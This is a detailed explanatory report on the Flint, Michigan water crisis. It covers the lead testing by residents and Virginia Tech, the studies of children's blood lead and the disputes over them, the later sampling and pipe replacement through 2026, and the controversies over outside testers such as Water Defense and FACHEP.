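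The city found 104 ppb of lead in Walters's water in February 2015, and a second test later found 397 ppb. She contacted the EPA, where the case reached Miguel Del Toral, a drinking water specialist in its Chicago office. When the EPA asked the state regulator about the results, the regulator blamed the plumbing in Walters's house. Del Toral inspected the house and found that the pipes were plastic, apart from a few minor connectors. Workers then dug up the service line and found that the section from the water main to the outside shut-off valve was lead, and that part of the rest was galvanised iron.

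Thirty more samples from the house contained between 200 and 13,200 ppb of lead. The EPA classes water with 5,000 ppb as hazardous waste. The water had been shut off and standing in the pipes for more than three weeks, so the highest readings do not represent what the family normally drank. But the lead in one of Walters's children's blood rose from 2 µg/dL before the switch to 6.5 afterwards, above the 5 µg/dL that the CDC then used to identify children with high levels.

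Del Toral reported these findings in an internal memo on 24 June 2015, *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* (Del Toral, 2015), and sent copies to four officials at the state regulator. He warned that lead was likely to rise because Flint had no corrosion control, and that flushing would probably keep the problem out of the official figure and give residents "a false sense of security". He asked the EPA to offer Flint expert help, review whether the city and state were breaking the rule, and check whether the city was leaving out tests that residents had requested.

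Del Toral could make this prediction without a citywide survey because he knew that the water was corrosive and untreated, that lead service lines were common in Flint, and that the testing method tended to miss particles.

The ACLU of Michigan published the memo's contents on 9 July. The same day, Flint's mayor drank a cup of tap water on local television to reassure residents, according to ABC17 News. Four days later Brad Wurfel, the regulator's spokesman, said that "anyone who is concerned about lead in the drinking water in Flint can relax". He called Walters's house an outlier, citing preliminary tests of at least 170 homes.

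The house was an outlier in that no other home in Flint had readings close to 13,200 ppb, but the lack of corrosion control affected every lead pipe in the city. Del Toral had also just criticised the method of the tests that Wurfel cited as independent reassurance.

The EPA did not publicly defend the memo. *The mom and the EPA 'rogue employee' who exposed Flint's water crisis* (The World, 2016) reports that Susan Hedman, the agency's regional head, apologised for the leak and called the memo a preliminary draft that should not have been released. In private the agency kept pressing the state, which agreed on 21 July to require corrosion control as soon as possible. On 17 August the state regulator wrote to the city recommending treatment by 1 January 2016. The memo's warning about corrosion control therefore had some effect, but residents were still hearing that their water met the federal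 standard.

### Error, incentive and concealment

The task force held the state regulator primarily responsible, saying it had misinterpreted the rule and so caused lead levels to be under-reported. It found that Flint's staff were unprepared to run the treatment plant full time and had acted on inaccurate guidance from the state. It also held the emergency managers responsible for choosing the river, and criticised the EPA for deferring to the state for too long. The EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency could have issued an emergency order in June 2015, the month Del Toral wrote the memo, instead of January 2016, according to PHCPPros' *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis*.

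Much of the failure looks like error. Cook openly explained the regulator's reading of the corrosion rule to the EPA, which would be odd if he knew that reading was wrong. The regulator also recommended flushing to water systems throughout Michigan, so it did not devise the practice to hide Flint's lead.

Officials also had reasons to prefer a low figure. A failed test would have meant warning the public and possibly replacing lead pipes at great expense, and it would have exposed the regulator's decision to let Flint operate without corrosion control. *MDEQ Mistakes and Deception Created the Flint Water Crisis*, a commentary on the Virginia Tech team's website, argues that this gave the regulator a vested interest in covering up the problem. Rosenthal's email shows that at least one official hoped the remaining results would be low, but an official could hope for that without wanting anyone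 to manipulate the tests.

The evidence of concealment is more serious but incomplete. Flint certified that it had sampled homes with lead service lines, but it lacked the records to know whether it had. The state also gave the EPA wrong information about corrosion control early in 2015, and did not acknowledge until late April that Flint had none. Both statements were false or unsupported, but proving deliberate concealment would require evidence that the people who made them knew this. The task force interviewed more than 60 people but could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

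A criminal trial might have settled the question. Prosecutors under Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, charged nine people, including the former governor, Rick Snyder. The cases ended without a trial after the state's supreme court ruled that a judge acting as a one-person grand jury had no authority to issue the indictments.

Nessel published a report on the investigation in August 2026 (News From The States, *Nessel releases final report on Department of Attorney General's Flint Water Crisis*, 2026). It acknowledges that none of the nine defendants was convicted and that all are presumed innocent. Some of the report is redacted because state law prohibits disclosing evidence that only the grand jury saw.

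## The Flint residents' lead survey of August 2015

In August 2015, while Michigan officials were telling Flint that its water met the federal lead rule, residents began collecting samples for a laboratory at Virginia Tech. They tested almost four times as many homes as the city had counted that year, and their 90th percentile lead level was more than twice the official one. The state dismissed the result until doctors also found more lead in the blood of Flint's children. Many of the same residents kept testing their taps for two more years, and their results showed the water recovering.

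### How residents took the samples

LeeAnne Walters's tap had produced the highest reading in the city's own tests. Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech had taught her by phone in April 2015 how to sample water, according to Virginia Tech Magazine's *They did nothing to deserve this*. She called him again on 4 August, upset that state officials had brushed off her concerns at a meeting. *Resignations Are Justified*, a post on the Virginia Tech team's website, dates the project from that call. By 13 August a residents' group called Water You Fighting For? was advertising free, independent water tests.

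The laboratory assembled 300 kits and hoped to get 75 back. Walters led the residents who handed out the kits at community sites and delivered them to people without transport. The volunteers did not know which homes had lead pipes, so they could not target those homes.

Each kit held instructions and three bottles. After the water had stood for at least six hours, the resident chose one tap and filled a one-litre bottle with cold water at normal flow. The resident then ran the tap for 45 seconds and filled a half-litre bottle, then ran it for another two minutes and filled a small third bottle. The first litre had been standing in the tap and the nearest pipes. The other two bottles showed how much lead remained once water from farther away had arrived.

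Analysts at Virginia Tech added nitric acid to every sample and left it for at least 16 hours. The acid dissolves lead particles and frees lead stuck to the bottle, which the instrument could otherwise miss. They then used a mass spectrometer, which turns the sample into charged atoms in a very hot gas, sorts them by mass and counts the lead atoms. It could reliably measure lead down to 1 ppb. They checked its readings throughout with blanks and spiked samples.

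Residents returned 277 of the 300 kits, although the team did not pay them for this first round. The high return rate reduces the risk of selection bias. If few residents had returned their kits, those who did might have been mostly people with rusty or foul-smelling water, who had more reason to take part.

The researchers removed nine of the returned samples from the final analysis. They looked for homes outside Flint's water system by checking each address and the water's general chemistry. Neither check depends on how much lead a sample contains, so the team had little opportunity to favour high results at this step.

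### A decision rule for ordinary homes

The federal limit of 15 ppb applies to a city's high-risk homes. The Virginia Tech team had no records of which homes had lead pipes, so its sample would include many low-risk ones, and a city with a serious problem might appear to pass.

To allow for this, the team set a stricter rule under which it would conclude that Flint had a very serious lead problem if more than 10 per cent of the first-draw samples were over 5 ppb. Choosing the rule beforehand matters because anyone with hundreds of readings can find some street or statistic that looks alarming. Flint Water Study published the rule together with the results in September 2015, so readers of that report had to take the team's word that the rule came first.

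The researchers based the 5 ppb threshold on their experience, and it was probably too low. Two years later, about a tenth of the homes they retested still had 7.9 ppb or more, so Flint would have exceeded the 2015 threshold again. But by then Edwards was describing the water as back in the normal range for a city with old lead pipes, according to Michigan Public's *Virginia Tech researcher says Flint water quality "normal"*.

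In 2015, however, Flint failed under either threshold. Of the first 252 samples, 101 (40.1 per cent) were over 5 ppb, four times the share the team had allowed. Of the same 252, 42 (16.7 per cent) were over 15 ppb, so Flint's ordinary homes failed the test that the law applies to the riskiest ones.

The team published with 48 of the 300 samples still missing. Late results can differ from early ones, but the team pointed out that the missing samples could not change its conclusion. Even if none of them contained any lead, 101 of the 300 homes would still be over 5 ppb and 42, or 14 per cent, would be over 15 ppb.

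### The 2015 report and the 2018 paper

People quote two sets of numbers for the survey. The lower ones come from the September 2015 report and the higher ones from the paper that Pieper and colleagues published in 2018, after the remaining kits had arrived.

| First-draw samples | September 2015 report | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Valid samples | 252 | 268 |
| Share over 15 ppb | 16.7% | 17% |
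| 90th percentile | 25.2 ppb | 26.8 ppb |
| Highest result | 158 ppb | 158 ppb |

Half of the 268 homes had 3.5 ppb of lead or less, but high results came from all over the city. The 90th percentile was above 15 ppb in each of the five main postcode areas, ranging from 16.5 to 33.2 ppb.

The later bottles showed that running the tap lowered the lead in most homes, but in 35 homes the water contained more lead after a minute than at the start. In one home, which would have easily passed a test of the first litre alone, lead rose from about 7 ppb to 1,051 ppb, probably because the flow had dislodged a piece of leaded rust. The team advised residents to use a certified filter or to run the kitchen tap at full flow for five minutes before taking water for drinking or cooking.

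The samples also contained evidence of where the lead was coming from. Flint had not added phosphate to its water for more than 15 months, yet the laboratory detected it in 99 per cent of the first-draw samples. The phosphate probably came from the crust that Detroit's treated water had left in the pipes. First-draw samples with more phosphate and iron also tended to have more lead, as one would expect if the crust was breaking up and releasing lead. The team had predicted this from the chemistry of the river water, and its laboratory tests had confirmed that the water was very corrosive to lead.

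### Why volunteers' homes were enough

The residents of the 268 homes volunteered rather than being chosen at random, so the survey cannot show what share of all Flint homes had water with more than 15 ppb of lead. People cannot see or taste lead, but they can see rust, and rustier water in this survey tended to contain more lead. Residents with rusty water may well have been keener to pick up a kit.

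If people whose water was over 15 ppb were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the survey's 17 per cent would correspond to about 9 per cent of all homes, just under the legal limit of 10 per cent. That would still not support the official figure, because the limit does not apply to a sample of all homes. Only about an eighth of the residents' samples are known to have come from homes with lead service lines. A lawful sample would have had about four times that share, which would probably have pushed the result back over the limit.

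The city was supposed to have tested its riskiest homes and found them acceptable. If that was true, the residents' sample of mostly safer homes should have done at least as well, but it did far worse. The official figure could still be right only if the laboratory had made a large error or the volunteers differed extremely from their neighbours. The results from blanks and known samples count against a laboratory error, and nobody produced evidence of such a difference.

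A few dozen homes with high lead results were enough to refute the state's advice that anyone worried about lead could relax, regardless of how their residents came to take part in the survey.

### Reconstructing a lawful sample

The Virginia Tech team also used a database of the city's pipe records, which the University of Michigan-Flint compiled in 2016, to estimate what a lawful test would have found. Among the surveyed homes, 32 had service lines made at least partly of lead, 44 had galvanised iron and 140 had copper. The material was unknown for another 51.

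Pieper and colleagues formed a group of 64 homes from all 32 with lead pipes and 32 chosen at random from those with copper or galvanised iron, and calculated the group's 90th percentile for lead. They repeated this with new random choices until they had ten groups. The ten 90th percentiles averaged 31.7 ppb, give or take 4.3, compared with the 11 ppb the city had reported.

The figure is only 5 ppb higher than the 26.8 ppb for the whole survey, although it comes from a sample with a much larger share of lead pipes. One reason is that lead levels were nearly as high in homes with galvanised or unknown pipes, where the medians were 5.8 and 6.3 ppb, compared with 7.6 for lead service lines and 2.4 for copper.

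The margin of 4.3 ppb makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The same 32 homes with lead appear in all ten groups, so the margin reflects only the random choice of the other 32. It does not account for errors in the pipe database or the effect of relying on volunteers. But correcting for these problems would have to cut the estimate by more than half to bring it below 15 ppb. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence that Flint would have failed a lawful test in the summer of 2015, but weaker evidence that the result would have been close to 32 ppb.

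### From dismissal to emergency

The governor's office had heard about lead before the survey began. On 22 July 2015 Dennis Muchmore, the governor's chief of staff, wrote to two state agencies that Flint's residents were worried and were "basically getting blown off by us". Two days later, according to Bridge Michigan's timeline of the official emails, the regulator's spokesman, Wurfel, assured Muchmore that residents did not need to worry about lead. A colleague had just told Wurfel that the official figure was 11 ppb and that the sampling rules targeted the worst plumbing. The rules did, but the city had not followed them, and the reassurance was false.

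When the residents' results came out, Wurfel told a Flint journalist that the Virginia Tech group specialised in looking for lead and found it wherever it went. He also suggested that giving broad health advice after some quick testing was irresponsible. The governor's task force later criticised the agency for trying to discredit the tests, according to Resilience's *Michigan DEQ's Responsibility to Ensure Public Safety Collapsed in Flint*.

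Wurfel had a reasonable point, since people mostly call in a lead specialist when they already suspect lead. That would explain why the group often finds high levels, but it does not show that any particular reading is wrong. The group also did not find high levels everywhere, as its Detroit survey showed the following year.

The second piece of evidence came in late September, when Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Hurley Medical Center in Flint, announced that more of the city's young children had high levels of lead in their blood. Her team's full analysis, *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children* (2016), compared blood tests of children under five from 2013, before the switch to the river, with tests from 2015. It counted results of at least 5 µg/dL as high.

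The share of Flint children with high blood lead levels rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, it rose by 6.6 percentage points. Outside the city, where the water had not changed, the researchers found no significant difference. These comparisons make other explanations less likely. A new laboratory method or a change in the weather should have affected children both inside and outside the city, and there is no reason why lead paint would have become more dangerous only where the water was worst.

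State officials played down this finding too. They stopped on 8 October, according to WSWS (2015), a socialist news site, and on 16 October Flint went back to Detroit's water. The timing suggests that the blood results led officials to change course when the water results alone had not. Different people had produced the blood results, using different data and testing children instead of taps, so an objection to Virginia Tech's methods did not apply to them.

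In late December the task force told the governor that the regulator had treated "technical compliance" as enough to guarantee safe water. The agency's director and Wurfel resigned. President Obama declared a federal emergency on 16 January 2016.

The CDC then did its own analysis. In *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016) divided 9,422 children's blood lead tests from homes on Flint's water system into four periods. The second period ends in January 2015, when the city warned residents about disinfectant by-products in the water. The warning was not about lead, but it probably led many families to drink less tap water.

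| Period | Tests | At or above 5 µg/dL | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit water, April 2013 to April 2014 | 2,408 | 3.1% | 1 |
| River water, before the warning | 1,694 | 5.0% | 1.46 (1.06 to 2.01) |
| River water, after the warning | 1,990 | 3.9% | 1.28 (0.92 to 1.76) |
| Detroit water again, to March 2016 | 3,330 | 1.4% | 0.75 (0.51 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a high result with those in the first period, after allowing for the child's age and the season. Season matters because children pick up more lead from dust and soil in warm weather. An interval that includes 1 means the difference could easily be due to chance.

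Only the rise in the second period passes that test. Most of the tests behind the fall to 1.4 per cent took place in winter, and the adjusted difference from the first period is not statistically significant. Both the CDC and Hanna-Attisha's team found that more children had high blood lead after the switch, but her team found that high results had doubled by 2015, while the CDC found its clearest increase in 2014 and a smaller, uncertain one in 2015. The two groups used different age limits and different sets of tests, which may explain part of the gap.

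Mary Jean Brown, the main author of the agency's 2004 report on Washington, also co-wrote the CDC paper. This time the paper warned that it might underestimate the effect on babies fed formula mixed with tap water, because so few children under one had been tested.

### The dispute about the size of the harm

In 2018 two specialists argued in the New York Times that the public had been given an exaggerated idea of what happened to Flint's children. Hernán Gómez was an emergency doctor and toxicologist at Hanna-Attisha's hospital, and Kim Dietrich was an epidemiologist who had studied lead for years. Their article was headlined "The Children of Flint Were Not Poisoned", as Epidemiology Monitor's *New Study Reveals Long Term Decline In Blood Lead Levels In Children* reports.

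Their case rested on a study by Gómez and others of 15,817 blood tests, the main figures of which appear in Michigan Public (2018). The average level in young children fell from 2.33 µg/dL in 2006 to 1.15 in 2016, with a slight rise during the crisis, from 1.19 in 2014 to 1.30 in 2015. It had risen by a similar amount, 0.12, in 2010–11, when nothing had happened to the water. Gómez and Dietrich concluded that the increase during the crisis could not be distinguished from ordinary variation, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Finally* (2018).

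They also thought the word "poisoned" did harm. In Michigan Public's *Calling Flint kids "poisoned" is inaccurate and harmful, says UM pediatrician* (2018), Gómez objected that the word marked a whole generation as less likely to go to college and more likely to commit crimes.

Comparing 2015 with 2014 is a poor test of the river water's effect. Flint switched to river water in April 2014, so children were drinking it for eight months of the baseline year. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that high blood lead results increased from June to August 2014. A yearly average dilutes that summer increase, and a citywide average can hide harm to infants, as it did in Washington.

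Gómez and his colleagues avoided the calendar problem in a second study, published in 2019, which compared the 18 months of river water with two earlier periods. Winkler's *What was the effect of the water supply change in Flint, MI* reports that average blood lead was 2.19 µg/dL in the first period, 1.47 in the second and 1.32 while Flint was using the river. But blood lead had been falling for years as children were exposed to less lead from other sources, and it might have fallen further without the switch. Testing that requires an estimate of what blood lead would have been without the switch, which a comparison of three averages does not provide.

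Hanna-Attisha replied that levels were low in 2016 largely because officials had responded to the crisis by warning the public, changing the water and handing out filters. In the same Detroit Free Press article, quoted by WSWS (2018), she argued that one poisoned child is too many. Her explanation makes sense for 2016 but cannot explain a low average in 2015, since most of that year came before the response.

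Her stronger argument is about the blood tests. Lead leaves the blood within months, and doctors usually test children at ages one and two, when many have stopped drinking formula. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), whose *Flint Tooth Fairy* project includes Hanna-Attisha, therefore call routine screening a poor indicator of lead from water. They set out to measure lead in the baby teeth of children who had lived in Flint at the time, because teeth keep a record of early exposure.

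The best estimate of the average effect on children's blood lead lies between the two positions. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* (2024) favors a figure of about 0.5 µg/dL, from an earlier study designed to separate the effect of the water from other causes. That is an increase of roughly a fifth, similar to the usual difference between winter and summer in Flint. The earlier study attributed more of the children's blood lead to paint, dust and other sources than to water, even during the crisis.

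Gómez and Dietrich were therefore right that the average increase was modest and that children a decade earlier had more lead in their blood. They went too far in treating the increase as indistinguishable from chance. In an interview published as *Current Lead Levels in Flint Michigan Children at Historic Lows*, a member of Gómez's team accepted that more children had been at higher risk during the switch than in 2013. The accuracy of the residents' water measurements does not depend on this dispute over blood lead.

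### Four more rounds in the same homes

The residents sampled again in March, July and November 2016 and in August 2017. The team invited only households from the first survey, dropped those that missed the second round, and now paid $20 for each set of bottles. Because the team followed the same homes, changes in the results could not be due to sampling different houses, as they could in the city's figures.

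The households that dropped out of the survey were not the ones with the worst water, so their leaving did not make the 2016 results look better. The 156 homes that took part in all of the first four rounds had a 90th percentile lead level of 28.0 ppb in August 2015, slightly higher than the 26.8 ppb for the whole survey.

Meanwhile, the state was testing homes whose pipes it had checked. The table compares the residents' later rounds with the official figures from the State of Michigan's *Six-month monitoring results*.

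| Residents' round | Residents' 90th percentile (ppb) | Official 90th percentile for that half-year (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 22.4 | 20 |
| July 2016 | 13.6 | 12 |
| November 2016 | 8.4 | 12 |
| August 2017 | 7.9 | 6 |

The two series fell together, at a time when the water treatment should have lowered them. In December 2015 the city began adding extra phosphate to Detroit's water to rebuild the crust in the pipes, and by March the residents' samples contained about as much phosphate as the engineers intended. In May 2016 officials asked everyone in Flint to run a bath tap at full flow for five minutes a day, for two weeks, to wash out loose lead.

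The agreement is less exact than it appears in the table, because the residents' sample still had too few lead pipes. When Pieper and colleagues rebuilt the August 2017 sample to meet the legal requirements, they got 10.7 ppb, compared with official results of 7 and 6 for that year. The team told reporters that the season probably explained the difference, since lead levels often rise in summer and the state had taken its samples in May. All three results were below 15 ppb, so by then the residents and the state agreed that Flint met the federal standard.

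These later rounds are also some of the best evidence that the first one was right. Virginia Tech's laboratory used the same method each time, so if contaminated bottles or an instrument that read too high had caused the first results, the error should have continued. If the researchers had been determined to find lead, as Wurfel implied, they could have stopped in 2015 or emphasised the homes where lead was still high, but they reported an improvement.

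The EPA's funding of the 2016 rounds is unlikely to explain their lower lead levels, because lead was lower still in the fifth round, which the team paid for with its own funds, public donations and a grant from a local foundation.

Lead levels fell citywide, but not in every home at the same time. In March 2016, one first-draw sample contained 2,253 ppb, and 24 of the 156 homes had at least 5 ppb more lead than in August 2015. Even in August 2017, the 90th percentile for the 22 homes with lead service lines was 71.5 ppb. With so few homes, that figure depends on the two or three with the most lead, but the people living in them were still at risk even though the city had passed.

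Virginia Tech and the EPA studied two of the worst homes together for three years. The EPA sampled the kitchen taps at normal flow to measure what people might drink, while the university ran outdoor taps at full force to find out how much loose lead remained in the pipes (Mantha, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes*). In the first home, the median lead level was 307.5 ppb on 4 April 2016. Two weeks later it was 1.5 ppb, so a single test that day would have suggested that the problem was over. By 5 May it was back up to 74.4 ppb. Lead levels stayed high in both homes until workers replaced the lead service lines.

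Edwards advised residents in 2017 to keep using filters. Many still refused to drink the water, and the city gave out nearly 300,000 cases of bottled water that August. Edwards told reporters that the loss of trust was "beyond the reach of science to solve" and that only years of trustworthy behaviour by government could repair it.

### Flint's water in 2026

Flint has met the federal standard in every six-month round since July 2016. It has also stayed below the 12 ppb limit that Michigan introduced in 2025. But the official figure has not fallen steadily. It was 10 ppb in the second half of 2023 and 1 ppb in the next round. Each round covers only about 60 sites, so a change of a few ppb means little.

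The choice of sites also affects the figure. It rose from 3 to 6 ppb in the second half of 2025, and Michigan EGLE's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026) attributes part of the rise to more businesses in the sample. EGLE, the state environment department, succeeded the regulator that had defended the 2015 tests. Businesses may use little water and have old plumbing, which can raise the lead level. The department needed them because the city had replaced the pipes at most houses with lead service lines, which removed those houses from the sampling pool.

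The figure was 3 ppb again for the first half of 2026. Michigan EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026) lists the 61 sites as 29 houses and 19 businesses with lead service lines, and 13 houses with copper pipes and lead solder. More than three quarters of the sites had lead lines, compared with about a tenth in the city's 2015 sample.

Workers removed the last known active lead service line on 31 July 2026. They had dug at almost 32,000 properties and replaced about 11,600 lines, for roughly $140 million. The city had finished replacing the lines covered by a legal settlement in July 2025, but about 500 others remained. Crews also capped nearly 1,400 lead lines and disconnected others where owners would not give consent, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026). Melissa Mays, a resident who helped lead the lawsuit behind the settlement, welcomed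 the milestone but said the city should have finished in 2020.

Replacing service lines does not remove lead from the plumbing inside buildings. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested drinking fountains in Flint's public schools in 2022 and 2023 for *Monitoring Advanced Hydration Station (AHS) Water Quality in Flint, MI, School Buildings*. Before filtering, the median lead level ranged from 6 to 14 ppb across three rounds of sampling, and 53 per cent of samples were over 10 ppb. The city's official 90th-percentile lead level in those years was between 8 and 10 ppb.

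The school sampling was a harsher test than the official sampling. The buildings were about 70 years old on average, and the researchers took two of the three rounds after weeks when hardly anyone had used the taps. They also collected only the first quarter of a litre, which had been standing closest to the fittings. But children do return to school after long holidays, and a figure based mainly on houses does not measure the lead in the water there. The filters worked, with no detectable lead in 98 per cent of the filtered samples.

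## Outside tests that were wrong or disputed, 2016 to 2022

The residents' survey gave people in Flint good reason to trust outsiders over officials, but some later outsiders were wrong. In early 2016 an environmental group called Water Defense warned that Flint's water might be unsafe for bathing, relying on a sponge that nobody had calibrated. Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech then quarrelled with another group of university researchers and with some of the residents he had worked with. In 2019 a private laboratory reported very large amounts of a probable carcinogen in a heartburn drug, but nearly all of it had formed during the test.

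### A sponge in the bath

The actor Mark Ruffalo founded Water Defense in 2010. Its chief technology officer, Scott Smith, came to Flint at residents' request in late January 2016, three months after the city had returned to Detroit's water. Flintwaterstudy's *Updates on Special Flint Sampling* (2016) says the group did not realise the city had switched back and went to the Flint River the next day for a baseline sample.

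Much of what is known about the group's methods comes from Edwards's team, which campaigned against the group. But Smith later accepted the team's main criticisms, and HuffPost did its own reporting in May 2016.

Smith had invented an absorbent foam that BP used to clean up its 2010 oil spill. His WaterBug, a foam sampler, floated in a bath and soaked up chemicals, which a laboratory then measured. Smith argued that a long soak reflected people's exposure in a bath better than filling a bottle did. The idea is reasonable. Scientists use absorbent samplers to find traces that a single bottle would miss, but they first have to work out how quickly the material absorbs each chemical.

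In one Flint bath, the WaterBug sponge measured 78 ppb of chloroform, while a bottle sample measured 13 ppb. Chloroform is one of the trihalomethanes, by-products that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in water. The EPA limit for trihalomethanes is 80 ppb, so the sponge result made ordinary water appear close to the legal limit.

A bottle holds a known volume, so an analyst can divide the amount of chloroform by the amount of water. A sponge keeps collecting chloroform from all the water that touches it. If it collected the chloroform from six litres and the laboratory reported the result as though it came from one, 13 ppb would become 78. The ratio would change with the chemical, the temperature and the length of the soak, so dividing every WaterBug result by six would not correct the error. The sponge needed calibrating for each chemical, and by the Virginia Tech team's account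 nobody had done it. In *A-List Actor But F-List Scientist*, Edwards warned that the sponge might give results 2 to 100 times as high as the method on which the EPA limit is based.

The WaterBug also collected chemicals from the air, because part of it floated above the surface. Edwards's team described a resident who became afraid to bathe after a WaterBug picked up a lot of acetone in her bathroom. She later realised that she kept several bottles of pure acetone nail polish remover there. A blank, meaning a second sponge floating in clean water in the same room, would have exposed the mistake by picking up acetone that could not have come from the tap.

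When testing for lead, the group often took ordinary water samples but from the wrong places, including hose taps, water meters and the drain valves of water heaters. These fittings are not meant for drinking water, so they may contain more lead. Water can also stand in them for weeks, and sediment settles at the bottom of a heater. In one home, the highest of five kitchen-tap samples from the river-water period contained 8 ppb, while a later sample from a hose tap in the basement contained 150 ppb. The basement result might help a plumber find a source of lead, but it is weak evidence of how much lead the household drank.

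Smith told an audience in March 2016 that he had been to 62 contamination disasters and had never seen such levels of chloroform. Water Defense later said, through Ruffalo's publicist, that it had not tested other cities for these by-products. Smith eventually explained that he had been comparing Flint's bathrooms with oil and chemical spills, where there is hardly any chloroform because the water has not been chlorinated. David Reckhow, a water contamination specialist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told HuffPost that Flint's levels were not unusual and were in many respects lower than those in his own home.

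The group gave residents laboratory reports of up to 97 pages that listed hundreds of chemicals but not the normal level of each. A sensitive enough test of almost any tap water will produce a frightening list.

Smith also had financial interests that he did not prominently disclose. Opflex, which made the foam, told HuffPost that he received royalties on it. Ruffalo's publicist replied that the WaterBug used a different formula and that Smith would never earn anything from its sales. Investors were also told that a company Smith owned would make water filters. Edwards's team at first accused Smith of trying to profit from the disaster, but later accepted that there was no evidence he had made money in Flint. These interests did not make the readings wrong, but they were a good reason for somebody without a stake in the foam to repeat the tests.

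In 2018 Smith wrote on the Virginia Tech team's website that bathing was "extremely unlikely" to have done significant harm, according to The Ballenger Report's *Flint bathing water has always been safe researcher now admits*. He also said that his samples taken by EPA-approved methods agreed with other scientists' results. The 13 ppb chloroform reading from the bottle was therefore sound, and Water Defense had it for that bath from the start.

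A water sample can be collected and analyzed correctly and still mislead if something is wrong with the plumbing. In 2017 one Flint home's lead readings rose into the thousands of ppb, although it reportedly had no lead service line, and several news outlets ran the story. According to emails Flintwaterstudy later published, Smith and a colleague had found lead fishing sinkers inside the home's pipes and told the EPA. Nobody has established how the sinkers got there. It would have been wise to inspect the pipes, as Miguel Del Toral did at LeeAnne Walters's home, before anyone published the numbers.

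### Bathing fears and shigellosis

Shigellosis is a bacterial infection that causes severe diarrhoea. It usually spreads when traces of an infected person's faeces reach someone else's mouth, so washing with soap is one of the best defences. Genesee County, which includes Flint, had about one case a month while the city used river water and nearly 14 a month from February to October 2016.

Edwards's team argued that Water Defense had contributed to the outbreak by scaring people out of washing. The timing fits, since Smith arrived just before cases began to rise. The water is an unlikely source, because the team found no *Shigella* in 150 samples from 30 homes in June 2016. Evidence also suggests that some residents were washing less, but the team overstated it in an article in *Citizen Science: Theory and Practice*, reporting that nearly 80 per cent of Flint residents surveyed had changed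 their bathing habits. The journal published a correction in an Editor's Note after a reader complained. The 371 residents surveyed all had rashes, and symptoms were among their main reasons for bathing differently. People with sore skin might have taken shorter showers regardless of what Water Defense said.

A follow-up survey asked 24 Flint residents who had caught shigellosis, and 52 per cent said they had changed their habits. That is more relevant but very small. (It also cannot be exactly right, since 12 of 24 people would be 50 per cent and 13 would be 54. Perhaps one person did not answer.)

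Residents had other reasons to fear the water. Officials had misled them about lead for more than a year, and a consultant who worked with the campaigner Erin Brockovich had told a television audience that bathing was unsafe. The outbreak also affected households in neighbouring Saginaw County, where fear of Flint's water is a less obvious explanation. Nobody compared infection rates between people who had heard the group's warnings and those who had not. The warnings may plausibly have made the outbreak worse, but the evidence does not prove it.

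### Edwards, FACHEP and the activists

The second dispute is harder to judge because Edwards was a party to it and his side has published far more about it than anyone else. His opponents were the Flint Area Community Health and Environment Partnership (FACHEP), a team from several universities led by Shawn McElmurry, an environmental engineer at Wayne State University in Detroit. The state hired the team in 2016 to find out whether the switch to river water had caused an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that people catch by breathing in droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria. The outbreak killed 12 people and made 79 others ill, according to Donnelly's *From Hero to Pariah, Flint Water Expert Fights for His Reputation*.

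By late 2016 Edwards was telling residents that lead was falling and that filtered tap water was at least as good as bottled water. FACHEP's preliminary work suggested the water might contain other pathogens, and some of its members worried about bacteria growing on the filters. Edwards thought they were frightening people with unfinished research. Pauli (2019), who worked with residents as part of FACHEP, writes in *Excerpt from Draft Chapter Flint Fights Back* that activists warmed to the group as they realised its message about safety would differ from Edwards's.

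These findings did not contradict each other, since lead levels can fall while filters carry bacteria. Much of the quarrel was about what to tell residents before the research was complete. In May 2017 a FACHEP member wrote on Facebook that the group was being prevented from disclosing the dangers of the bacteria. Edwards demanded that McElmurry disavow such statements. McElmurry answered that the members were speaking as residents, not for the group.

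The state made the more serious scientific criticism. In 2018, FACHEP was about to publish two papers, one linking the change of water to the outbreak and the other describing the *Legionella* its researchers had found in local plumbing. MDHHS's *Numerous Flaws Found in Flint Area Community Health and Environment Partnership* (2018), a press release from the state health department, objected that 16 of the 18 bacterial samples belonged to a type called serogroup 6, which had not been found in any patient in the county. The usual urine test for the disease mainly detects a different type and can miss serogroup 6, but the department said that doctors had also made wide use of cultures. It quoted KWR, a Dutch institute the state had asked to review the project, as saying that the paper on the outbreak left out the raw numbers and treated a statistical association as proof of cause.

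The department was hardly neutral, since its director and its chief medical executive, Eden Wells, were both facing criminal charges over the crisis. The Office of Special Counsel's *Investigator's Report* (2017) accused Wells of threatening to withhold FACHEP's funding unless it stopped looking for the source of the outbreak. No court convicted either of them, but the accusation against Wells helps explain why residents might have believed that somebody was suppressing the research. FACHEP (2018) denied the allegations against it and pointed out that its papers had passed peer review. Peer review offers some reassurance, though reviewers rarely see enough to check the raw data.

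Edwards then complained to Michigan's licensing department that McElmurry had falsely claimed, when applying for a federal grant, to have five years of research on Flint's water system and a complete computer model of it. The department's report, which appears in Flintwaterstudy's *Part X. Conclusion of First LARA Investigation into Dr. McElmurry* (2019), found that he had misrepresented his experience and used the doctoral research of another engineer, Kasey Faust, without proper credit. The department wrote that his overstatement "definitely bordered on being dishonest".

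The same report concluded that McElmurry had not broken the standards of practice for engineers, and that there was too little evidence to call him incompetent to lead the project. But it is inconsistent, suggesting at one point that he may have violated a different part of the state's occupational code. The department took no action. Wayne State University called him an academic of the highest character and the online attacks on him vitriolic, and said it had received no formal request to investigate.

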